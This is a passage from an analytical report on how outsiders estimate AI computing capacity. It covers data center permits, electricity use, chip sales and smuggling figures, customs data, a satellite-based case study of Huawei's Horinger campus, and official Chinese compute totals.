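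Even a thorough search of permits may not account for all of one organization's computing. According to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), Anthropic had contracted for 15 GW of computing by October 2026, but only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of it could be tied to specific sites. The rest may not have a site yet, or the parties may not have named it. A government program that rented space in commercial data centers would present the same difficulty, and its contracts would probably get less press coverage than Anthropic's.

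### Estimating electricity use without meters

An analyst can learn from a permit how much electricity a site might use. Measuring its actual use takes meter readings, which are rarely public for individual data centers. Slashdot's *Just 400 US Data Centers Use More Electricity Than Michigan* (2026) quotes a WIRED report that federal and state governments don't track data centers' electricity use separately, and that operators and utilities don't have to disclose figures for particular sites.

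A Harvard-led team tried to fill this gap by estimating the electricity use of 403 large American data centers from May 2024 to April 2025. The researchers started with a commercial database and used satellite images to document the size of the sites. They based each estimate on the database and their own calculations of size and operating hours, according to National Geographic's *Most Powerful Data Centers Use as Much Electricity as an Entire State* (2026).

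Edwards (2026), in *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*, reported the study's central estimate as about 82 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 1.8 percent of American electricity consumption, with a range of 68 to 99 TWh. An earlier manuscript by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, gave 93.66 TWh, or at least 2.1 percent, for the same number of sites and the same period.

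The manuscript shows how much of the result is inference. It assumes that the data centers drew, on average, 66.3 percent of their power capacity over the year. Working backward from its total gives:

- Average power use = 93.66 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 10.7 GW
- Total power capacity = 10.7 GW ÷ 0.663 ≈ 16.1 GW
- Average capacity per site = 16.1 GW ÷ 403 ≈ 40 MW

The last figure matches the average capacity that the manuscript gives for its data centers. If the published version kept the same capacities, the range of 68 to 99 TWh would correspond to average use of 48 to 70 percent of capacity. The choice of this percentage could therefore account for the whole range.

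Applying one percentage to every site is a reasonable way to estimate a national total, but it is much less informative about a single site. A data center that ran at full load all year would get the same estimate as a half-empty one of equal capacity. Analysts therefore cannot use the study to check independently whether a particular site is busy.

The data centers in the study were also small by the standards of frontier AI. In the manuscript, half had a capacity of 36 MW or less, about a quarter of the capacity of one Abilene building. Not all of them do AI work, and the study leaves out on-site generation, which is being used for much of the new capacity.

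Total electricity sales might reveal a large site even if its own bills stay private. *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) reports that large data centers account for at least 10 percent of the electricity sold in four or more states. A new site that drew hundreds of megawatts from the grid could raise a state's sales by more than known customers would explain. Analysts would still have to find the site, and one with its own gas plant might not appear in the sales figures.

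### What Abilene's residents knew

Developers can keep a project quiet locally even when its permits are on file. In 2024, Stargate Abilene's developers obtained two kinds of minor permit for the 10 turbines and 62 diesel generators. Texas regulators normally use these permits for small polluters such as gas stations and dry cleaners. Neither kind requires an environmental study, a public notice or a comment period.

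Construction began that summer. Omaira Garcia, who owns a small ranch next to the site, told Floodlight that nobody informed her of the plans until well after work had started. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025. Later that year the developers applied to add 41 turbines under a major air permit, which does require environmental review and public comment. Garcia learned of the application from Floodlight's reporters. It was still pending in July 2026.

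Many developers require local governments and residents to sign non-disclosure agreements. Others file applications through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, so searching for the parent company turns up nothing until someone links it to the subsidiary.

These methods conceal a project better from neighbors who don't know there is anything to look for than from a determined investigator. Floodlight's reporters found minor permits for 38 Texas data centers, covering more than 2,100 diesel generators, because the state kept the records. A foreign intelligence service could have done the same.

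The sequence of permits is a larger problem for estimates of size, because a project can grow to several times the size its early permits indicate. An analyst who read only the 2024 permits for the Abilene site would have counted 10 turbines, but a year later its developers wanted 51. Vantage first obtained permits for 22 diesel generators at its San Antonio site and now wants more than 80. James Doty, who spent nearly 30 years at the Texas environmental regulator, doubts that Abilene's developers decided at the last minute to expand and suspects that they wanted to get a "foot in the door".

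Permits can also overstate a project's scale. Developers sometimes shrink or delay a project after its approval, but the documents still describe the original plan. For example, Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in January 2025. Analysts need later images to see how much of the plan the developer has built.

### Records outside the United States

Local governments differ in what they publish, more so between countries than within the United States. Where no permits are available online, Epoch AI can't forecast a site's development as far ahead, especially before construction starts.

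The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, as adopted in 2023, requires data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their energy use to a European database. The public can see only combined totals, and data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers* estimates that data centers used at least 485 TWh worldwide in 2025, with 247 TWh in the United States, 86 TWh in Europe, and the remaining 152 TWh in China and all other countries combined. The German institute found no reliable data on how much of data centers' electricity comes from the grid and how much is generated on site, which it blames on a lack of transparency.

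## Chip sales, shipments and customs data

Analysts can estimate how many AI chips each designer has sold and then try to work out who bought them. This method doesn't depend on finding a data center first, so it includes chips in buildings that analysts have missed in satellite images and permits. On its own, it doesn't show where the chips are.

Analysts can count AI chips because so few companies sell them. Chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei account for the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. The four American companies publish revenue every quarter and audited accounts every year. They also depend on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, for their most advanced chips, so analysts can compare sales estimates with what TSMC could have produced.

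### From revenue to chips

Nvidia rarely discloses how many chips it has sold, but it reports its revenue from data center computing, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, using executives' remarks to investors, and divides each model's part by an estimated average price. For the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the newer H200, the calculation is roughly:

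- Number of chips = $126 billion ÷ $30,000 ≈ 4.2 million

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is close to that figure but isn't independent of it. Correcting a coding error had pushed the estimate above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which lowered the estimate again. Blackwell, the next generation of chips, is a better test of the model. Epoch AI estimated 2.54 million chips by the same date, about 15 percent below Huang's figure of 3 million.

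Google's chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), take more steps because Google doesn't report what it spends on them. It buys them from Broadcom, which does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Epoch AI therefore works from Broadcom's revenue. For 2025 the steps were:

- Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking ≈ $20 billion
- Custom AI chips = $20 billion × 65% ≈ $13 billion
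- Google's part = $13 billion × 90% ≈ $12 billion

The price also has to be estimated indirectly. Epoch AI adds up the cost of a TPU's silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, which comes to about $5,000 for the seventh generation. It assumes that Broadcom keeps around 60 percent of the selling price as gross profit, so the cost is about 40 percent of the price, and the price is about $12,000.

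The result depends heavily on which TPUs Google bought. With $12 billion, it could have bought 1 million seventh-generation TPUs or 2.9 million of a cheaper model, the v6e, at $4,100 each. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions after experts said that Google switches to new models faster than Epoch had thought. The revision raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5 percent and of their total computing capacity by 36 percent.

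*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. The computing capacity of these shipments grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents (H100e), because the average chip was also more powerful (about 2.5 H100e, up from about 2.1). CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom began production shipments of a new model, the TPU 8i, during its fiscal third quarter. The 2 million H100e shipped was about eight times the capacity that Epoch AI estimated for Stargate Abilene at one stage of its construction. An outsider could estimate this output within months without locating any of the chips.

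### What the factories could have made

An AI chip needs processor silicon, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging to join them, all of which have been in limited supply. Epoch AI uses TSMC's revenue, reports of packaging capacity and memory makers' disclosures to estimate the quarterly world supply of each. It then calculates how much of that supply the chips in its own counts would have used. A share above 100 percent would mean that the chip counts were too high or the supply estimates too low. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists this check among the uses of the data.

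Amazon's Trainium2 chip shows why it helps to check estimates against manufacturing data. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million of the chips, largely by extrapolating from two big campuses it had studied in satellite images. In February Amazon disclosed a figure of just over 1.4 million. A year earlier, Morgan Stanley had used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast production of 1.1 million in 2025, which is much closer to Amazon's figure. The images did not show how many chips Amazon had elsewhere, and Epoch AI overestimated that number.

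The next step is to assign the chips to owners. Epoch AI (2026) attributes TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon. It attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group. By the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### Adding up China's chips

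Counting chips is harder in China, where much of the supply comes from companies that disclose less, from smugglers or from foreign data centers. Epoch AI relies on other analysts' estimates of Huawei's sales. Most of them put 2024 shipments of Huawei's Ascend 910B chip at 400,000 to 450,000, but the Financial Times reported 200,000.

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), published by the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, the analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to count every AI chip available to Chinese companies. He divided the chips into four groups.

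| Source of chips | Estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | about 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in foreign data centers | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal purchases have the narrowest interval because the sellers are public companies and Nvidia designed several chips specifically for China. But counting these chips in H100e can understate their usefulness. Nvidia's H20, weakened to comply with American export controls, has about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic performance, so nearly 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100e. Yet the H20 has unusually high memory bandwidth, and Zakaria considers it arguably better than an H100 for running finished models.

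Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total, and nine smaller companies for the rest. This total is uncertain partly because Zakaria converted the chips to H100e using their published specifications, and they may not perform that well in practice.

Analysts know least about the largest group. Zakaria started with foreign data centers known to serve Chinese companies, especially a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and added an allowance for unreported ones. He asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him. Another post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a possible range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e, with the lower figure more likely if press reports are accurate.

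Zakaria doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries. A reader reasonably disagreed, since a run that stays inside one Malaysian data center doesn't need a fast connection to China.

The interval for the total is crude. Its ends are close to the sums of the four lower ends and the four upper ends, which would be right only if all four estimates erred in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, the interval would be narrower, at very roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. But Zakaria is confident only that the total is right "within an order of magnitude" and would be shocked if it were much more accurate than that.

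Without the rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million H100e inside China. A possible official comparison comes from a Chinese government speech, cited by another reader, that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, where a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. This equals about 800,000 H100e if the government counted 8-bit operations. If it counted 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the speed, it equals 1.6 million, not far from Zakaria's count. An official number is hard to use unless the government also explains what it counted.

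### The same answer from the demand side

Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino tried to answer the same question without counting chips. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, he estimated how much computing China's chatbots, business software, video generators, surveillance systems and training runs need, and how many chips that would take. The two didn't compare notes until they had finished. Corvino also got about 2.8 million H100e:

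- Chips for inference = 237,000 H100e running continuously ÷ 55% average use ≈ 431,000 H100e
- Chips for training = 298 million H100e-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip ≈ 128,000 H100e
- Minimum stock ≈ 558,000 H100e
- Total stock = 558,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The last step multiplies the estimate by five, because Corvino assumed that only about 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment, with the rest in transit, in reserve, awaiting installation or idle between training runs. He based this percentage on conversations and the range that other people use, not on measurements. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million.

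The calculation also seems to count some idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips that are waiting for requests and training chips that are unused for eight months of the year. On average, about 271,000 H100e are running at once, 237,000 for inference and 34,000 for training. If 20 percent of all chips are working, the total would be only about 1.4 million, half of Corvino's figure.

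The agreement is therefore weak evidence for 2.8 million, because a method that could easily have given 1.4 million or 5.6 million can't confirm a particular number between them. It does show that Zakaria's count is compatible with a plausible estimate of what China does with its chips, and a tenfold difference would have been informative. Corvino acknowledges that both totals could be wrong "in ways that happen to equalize".

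### How many chips smugglers moved

Analysts estimate the number of smuggled chips by extrapolating from cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

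The researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and adds up the results. They modeled one route in which shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers and ship them on, and another in which a front company sets up as a real cloud provider, buys chips in large volumes and re-exports some of them. The researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers thought these claims were probably unreliable.

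Zakaria used the CNAS median for 2024 and ran his own simulation for 2025, which first gave 240,000 H100e. His median rose 30 percent, to 312,000, after news of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates and gives a higher median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

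The first starts with chips that smugglers allegedly diverted from legitimate buyers or that have gone missing. The known cases come to about 282,000 H100e. Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, account for almost 90 percent of this. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 in its data centers. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and failed shipments, then raised it to account for undetected cases. It assumed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Its median estimate was about 530,000 H100e.

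For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of smuggled-chip sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This gave about 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI then averaged the simulated results from the two estimates, giving more weight to the first. It notes that averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated.

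The estimates from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI all fall within one another's intervals, but they share much of their source material. Zakaria's figure for 2024 is the CNAS median, Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers from CNAS, and all three used many of the same news reports. Their units also differ. Zakaria treated the 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, but Epoch AI calculates that the CNAS model implies 103,000, because about a third of the chips were older A100s.

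The disagreement has only a small effect on a national total. Replacing Zakaria's median with Epoch AI's would raise his total for China from about 2.8 to 3.05 million H100e, well inside his interval. The disagreement matters more for estimates of a covert project, which might rely on smuggling for most of its chips.

### Customs records

Most international shipments appear in two countries' customs records, as an export in one and an import in the other, so analysts can look for mismatches. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz argues in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (2026) that the gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling.

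If these servers had the same prices and mix of chips as those in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would correspond to about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median for all smuggling. But some of these chips may also appear in the known cases, so adding this figure to the others could count them twice. Mismatches can also have innocent causes. If a Malaysian company sells a server to a buyer in Hong Kong who sends it on to the mainland, China may record Malaysia as the origin while Malaysia records Hong Kong as the destination.

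Customs officers also depend on shippers to label their goods honestly. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million worth of AI servers that the shipper had falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). CNAS mentions smugglers who relabeled their shipments as tea or toys. An analyst who searched trade records for servers would miss all of these shipments.

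Customs data can show a large flow of hardware without showing where it ends up. In March 2025, Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion, up 366 percent from a year earlier. Tom's Hardware asked whether Malaysia was building data centers or passing chips on to China. Both were probably happening, since Southeast Asian data centers are the largest part of Zakaria's estimate for rented computing.

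Individual documents are more useful for identifying buyers and routes than for measuring volume. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, draws on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registries. Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. She also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Together, the purchases and shipments are worth less than 1 percent of the alleged Supermicro sales. Kondi thinks her findings almost certainly understate the problem, because she counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

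She also looked into who owns Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. A rival government could find this more useful than another estimate of the total, because it suggests whom to investigate.

Governments may soon have better records than outside researchers do. On November 16, 2026, the United States introduced license requirements for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. American officials will be able to see who applies and for how many chips, but the public may not.

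Trade data are more reliable for national totals. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production that 72 percent of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million H100e inside China gives a similar share, 9 percent of the world total of 20 million that he used, though the dates differ slightly.

### Chips sold and sites found

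Sales estimates also let analysts estimate how much their search for sites has missed. Epoch AI compares the capacity of the data centers in its database with the worldwide capacity implied by chip sales. On December 3, 2026, the database covered an estimated 46 percent of that capacity. The 90% interval was 30 to 79 percent, so 21 to 70 percent of the world's AI computing was probably at sites the database didn't include.

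Most of the missing capacity is probably not secret. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and its database is weighted toward the United States. Data centers below 100 MW, each too small to attract much attention, could together hold a lot of computing capacity. Analysts may also know about a building but have no good way to measure its capacity, as with Amazon's data centers that have no visible fans.

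Delivery delays can make the gap between total chip sales and the chips at known sites look bigger than it is. Epoch AI found that world AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the chips sold in the latest quarter make up about a fifth of all those ever sold. Epoch AI assumes that chips take about three months to go into service, so anyone who compared known sites with total sales would wrongly count that fifth as missing.

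Coverage also varies by owner. Epoch AI estimated that the two Amazon campuses held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, nearly three-quarters of the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed, so the search for sites was close to complete for that chip. If a government makes its own chips and publishes nothing, analysts have no sales figures to compare with their site estimates.

The two sides of the comparison are not fully independent, because Epoch AI usually infers a site's chips from its data on chip sales and ownership. If Epoch AI assumed a company was buying newer chips than it was, it would overestimate both the computing power sold to that company and the computing power at its sites, so the coverage figure might hardly change.

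The gap is large enough to contain a covert project. Even if coverage were 79 percent, the remaining 21 percent of Zakaria's 20 million H100e would be 4.2 million, more than his total for China. The world's stock has grown since. An analyst looking for such a project would do better to compare each owner's purchases with its known sites, as the Trainium2 figures allow, and investigate any large remainder. This works best for companies that disclose what they buy, and a government that diverted chips from many owners could keep each remainder small.

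## Combining the methods in a closed country: Huawei's Horinger campus

In the United States, analysts can often check an estimate from satellite images against a permit or utility filing. China publishes few such documents, so estimating the size of a Chinese site is a harder test of these methods. Cottier and Bye (2026) attempted this for Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study of a campus in Inner Mongolia where Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, runs its own chips.

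### Finding the AI buildings

The campus has West, South and North zones. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), builders started clearing land for all three in October 2023, after an official ceremony, and demolished villages for the site. Huawei's documents mention "hypernode" servers, which are mainly for training and running large models. Cottier and Bye took this as a sign that much of the campus is for AI, and bought high-resolution satellite images to find out which parts.

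All three zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings, but the cooling equipment differs. In an August 2026 image of the North zone, one building has three cooling towers and several small chillers on its roof, and its neighbor has no visible cooling. The roofs in the South zone hold many more towers and chillers. Modern AI servers tend to have more than 10 times the industry's average power density, so the North buildings, with so little cooling, probably don't contain them. Their cooling had not changed for at least six months, which makes unfinished construction a less likely explanation. An estimate based on floor area would have included the North zone and badly overstated the campus's AI capacity.

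That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South. With the cooling model described earlier, Cottier and Bye estimated that they could support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI then allows for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76 percent for the wider district, the Horinger New Area:

- IT power in use when all four buildings are open = 286 MW × 76% ≈ 217 MW

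### Which buildings are running

Epoch AI's timeline implies the following figures for each building:

| Building | IT power | Compute capacity | Judged operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e | June 2025 |
| 4 (South) | 45 MW | 22,000 H100e | May 2026 |
| 5 (South) | 83 MW | 40,000 H100e | August 2026 |
| 2 (West) | 46 MW | 23,000 H100e | December 2026 (forecast) |

The evidence for the first three buildings is mostly colored smears on the cooling fans, which indicate moving blades. Epoch AI used the same sign in Utah. An image from March 2026 also shows what looks like water vapor above Building 1. On the same day, Building 4 had its cooling towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so the researchers didn't count it. By May, its fans were turning and cars were parked in front.

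These are the dates of the images, and a building may have started running weeks or months earlier. Moving fans show that a building is running, but they don't show whether its racks are full.

For Building 2, Epoch AI relied on a local government announcement that the building had finished its "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing the servers and forecast an opening in late December. Local officials in China publish some of what an American permit would contain, at least for projects they want to promote, but they would have no reason to do so for a covert project.

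### From megawatts to chips

The three buildings in operation have 170 MW of IT power. To work out which chips fill them, Cottier and Bye looked at what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. This gave a mixture of two models, the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C, in Building 1, and only the 910C in the others. Huawei's disclosures put the 910C at about 0.76 H100e, and ChinaTalk's figures imply about 0.34 for the 910B. The calculation is then:

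- 105,000 Ascend 910Cs × 0.76 ≈ 79,800 H100e
- 8,000 Ascend 910Bs × 0.34 ≈ 2,700 H100e
- Total ≈ 82,500 H100e

Cottier and Bye's own total is 81,000 H100e, and rounding probably explains the small difference. The estimate works out to about 1.5 kW of IT power per chip, roughly what an H100 needs, for about three-quarters of an H100's performance.

The estimate depends heavily on whose chips are inside. At Stargate Abilene's ratio of computing to IT power, 170 MW would support about 210,000 H100e, more than two and a half times the Horinger estimate. Huawei is very likely to use its own chips in its flagship data center, but analysts studying a covert project might not know the supplier and would have to allow for either kind of chip.

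### Where the uncertainty comes from

The 90% interval for the campus is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, an almost fourfold range. Much of this spread probably comes from the cooling model, which Epoch AI puts within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases. If the model's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that factor becomes about 1.5 for 90% of cases. This error alone would give Horinger a range of about 53,000 to 125,000 H100e.

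The occupancy rate matters nearly as much. It describes a whole district, and Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier than the others there. The estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100e if every rack were full and fall to about 53,000 if half were.

The four-month lag matters less, because a slightly different lag would mainly change the mix of chips in Building 1, the smallest of the three. The chips' performance is a more serious source of doubt, since the figure of 0.76 H100e comes from Huawei's own disclosures.

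Cottier and Bye also checked their result against Huawei's total sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so the campus would have used about 11 percent of those that could have been in service by August. That share is believable for a flagship site, but the roughly 20 percent needed at the top of the interval is also possible. The check could therefore have revealed an estimate that was ten times too high, but it can't narrow the interval.

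### The gap with Colossus 2

The estimate is precise enough to show that Horinger has far less computing capacity than the world's largest AI data center, the comparison that most interested the researchers. That data center is Colossus 2, the Memphis site that Epoch AI now lists as SpaceX's, and it has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. It would still have eight times as much if Horinger's capacity were at the top of the estimated interval.

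The two sites are closer in power than in computing capacity. Epoch AI's August estimate for Colossus 2 was 946 MW of IT power, between five and six times Horinger's 170 MW. Most of the remaining difference in capacity comes from the chips, since Nvidia's B200 and B300 each provide about 2.5 H100e. A rival that compared only megawatts would think Huawei much closer to the lead than it is.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a fourteenfold gap corresponds to about 27 months, which would make Horinger comparable to the site that was the world's largest in the summer of 2024.

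The Horinger campus is probably among China's largest data centers. Epoch AI searched the country's main data center hubs, reviewed several of the top contenders in depth, and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it: Huawei's campus at Wuhu and a VNET campus at Ulanqab. The search could have missed a site outside the hubs.

Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 351 MW and 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when Building 6, its fifth AI building, opens. The match with the top of the current interval is a coincidence. The forecast is based on a report that the building can hold 100,000 of Huawei's next-generation chips, and on how long similar buildings took to finish. A separate, unconfirmed report mentions a second phase that could expand the campus to as many as 50 buildings. If that is true, the current forecast is a poor guide to the site's eventual size.

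### An official total for the whole country

ChinaTalk's figures imply that the chips inside China total roughly 1.8 million H100e, and Horinger holds less than 5 percent of that. The Chinese government also publishes a national total, so this is a rare case where an outside count can be compared with an official one.

A ChinaTalk reader cited a speech that gave a total of 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. The speaker appears to have been Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration. Trivium China's *Liu Liehong talks up China’s AI surge* (2026) reports that he addressed the China Development Forum on March 23, 2026. The total was hard to interpret without its numerical precision.

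The agency stated the numerical precision in June, in its annual report on digital development. A story from the state news service Xinhua, *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026), gives the figure as 1.59 million petaflops at FP16 (16-bit numbers). CCPIT's English summary, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), omits the precision.

With the H100's speed halved for 16-bit operations, the conversion is:

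- H100 peak at 16 bits = 1.979 × 10^15 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.99 petaflops
- Official total = 1,590,000 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.61 million H100e

This assumes that officials added up the chips' peak speeds and that the other chips in China also run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

The official total is about 12 percent lower than ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China, which is about 1.82 million H100e. The two figures are close given how different their sources are, so a tenfold error in ChinaTalk's count is very unlikely.

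### What the official total includes

The agreement is less exact than it looks, because it is unclear from the published summaries whether the official figure includes smuggled chips, chips still in boxes, or older processors that ChinaTalk didn't count. Without smuggled chips, the outside count would be 1.36 million H100e, and the official total would be about 18 percent above it instead of 12 percent below. The comparison therefore can't show how many chips have been smuggled, which is the part of the outside count that most needs checking.

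Data center operators may also have reasons to report selectively. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) describes new guidelines that require any data center receiving government support to use only domestic chips, so an operator with smuggled Nvidia chips would have reason not to mention them. But the central government has also encouraged local governments to build quickly, with subsidies and other incentives, which could tempt them to exaggerate.

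The government can directly monitor only part of the total. Gao (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, reported from a national conference on data policy that the government's new national platform could monitor 857,000 petaflops in December 2025 and assign work to 96,000. Even if all 857,000 petaflops were AI computing, they made up only 54 percent of the official year-end total. By the end of March 2026, the platform had connected 1.37 million petaflops out of a new total of 1.88 million, according to CGTN (2026). Officials presumably get figures for the rest from surveys or from operators and local governments.

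An earlier official figure gives another reason for caution. A deputy minister of industry and information technology put China's AI computing at 788,000 petaflops in June 2025, according to the Henan provincial government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). Tao says this figure is also at 16-bit precision. If both official totals are right, China added about 810,000 H100e in six months, nearly as much as all the Chinese-made chips that ChinaTalk counted. Legal sales of Nvidia's H20 had stopped in April, and ChinaTalk's median estimate of smuggling in all of 2025 was only 312,000 H100e.

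A change in what officials counted is more likely than such a surge in supply. The two figures come from different agencies, which may define AI computing differently. According to Tao, the market research firm IDC had forecast 1,037,000 petaflops for the end of 2025, and the official total was 53 percent higher. If the definition changed, the close match with ChinaTalk's count could be partly luck.

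Even one agency's reports can be hard to compare from year to year. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), the previous edition of its annual report, gave the country's total computing power as 280,000 petaflops at 32-bit precision. A reader who compared this with the 1.59 million without noticing the change of units would conclude that China's computing power had grown almost sixfold in a year.

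The national total also measures capacity, some of which may be idle. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* argues that China has built more AI computing than it uses. About a quarter of the racks in the Horinger district are empty, which is consistent with this argument.

Analysts also can't tell from the total where the chips are. Officials have announced that China has 42 clusters of 10,000 AI chips, and that more than 80 percent of its AI computing is in eight national hubs. This helps analysts decide where to search first, but the computing outside the hubs could still be as much as 380,000 H100e, more than four times Horinger's capacity.

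## From data center capacity to the compute of a training run

The estimate of 81,000 H100e for Huawei's Horinger campus describes how fast the site could calculate, not how much compute went into any model Huawei has trained there. The compute of a training run also depends on how many of the chips worked on it, how efficiently they ran and for how long, and satellite images and permits don't show any of these.

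### Two formulas

Analysts have two standard ways to estimate training compute. One starts with the model:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only these active parameters. The formula covers pre-training, and analysts have to add the compute for later stages separately.

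The other formula starts with the hardware:

- Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov described his earlier guess about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them:

- Training tokens = 650 billion × 120 = 78 trillion
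- Training compute = 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

He had also supposed that the run used about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would take about 88 days to complete a run of this size, which is a plausible length. The guesses are therefore consistent with each other, although they could still be wrong.

### The largest run a site could hold

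For a site, analysts use the hardware formula. Suppose that Huawei put all of Horinger's chips to work on one run of 10^26 FLOP, at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization. With the H100's 16-bit peak of 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second, and assuming that Huawei's chips slow down in the same proportion, the calculation is:

- Speed in use = 81,000 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 40% ≈ 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second
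- Time = 10^26 ÷ (3.2 × 10^19) ≈ 3.1 million seconds ≈ 36 days

The utilization is an assumption. The run would take 48 days at 30 percent and 29 days at 50 percent. Training at 8-bit precision would halve any of these times. Uncertainty about the site's capacity has a larger effect. Across the 90 percent interval for Horinger, the 36-day estimate ranges from 21 to 81 days. Much of this uncertainty comes from estimating the site's power from its cooling equipment.

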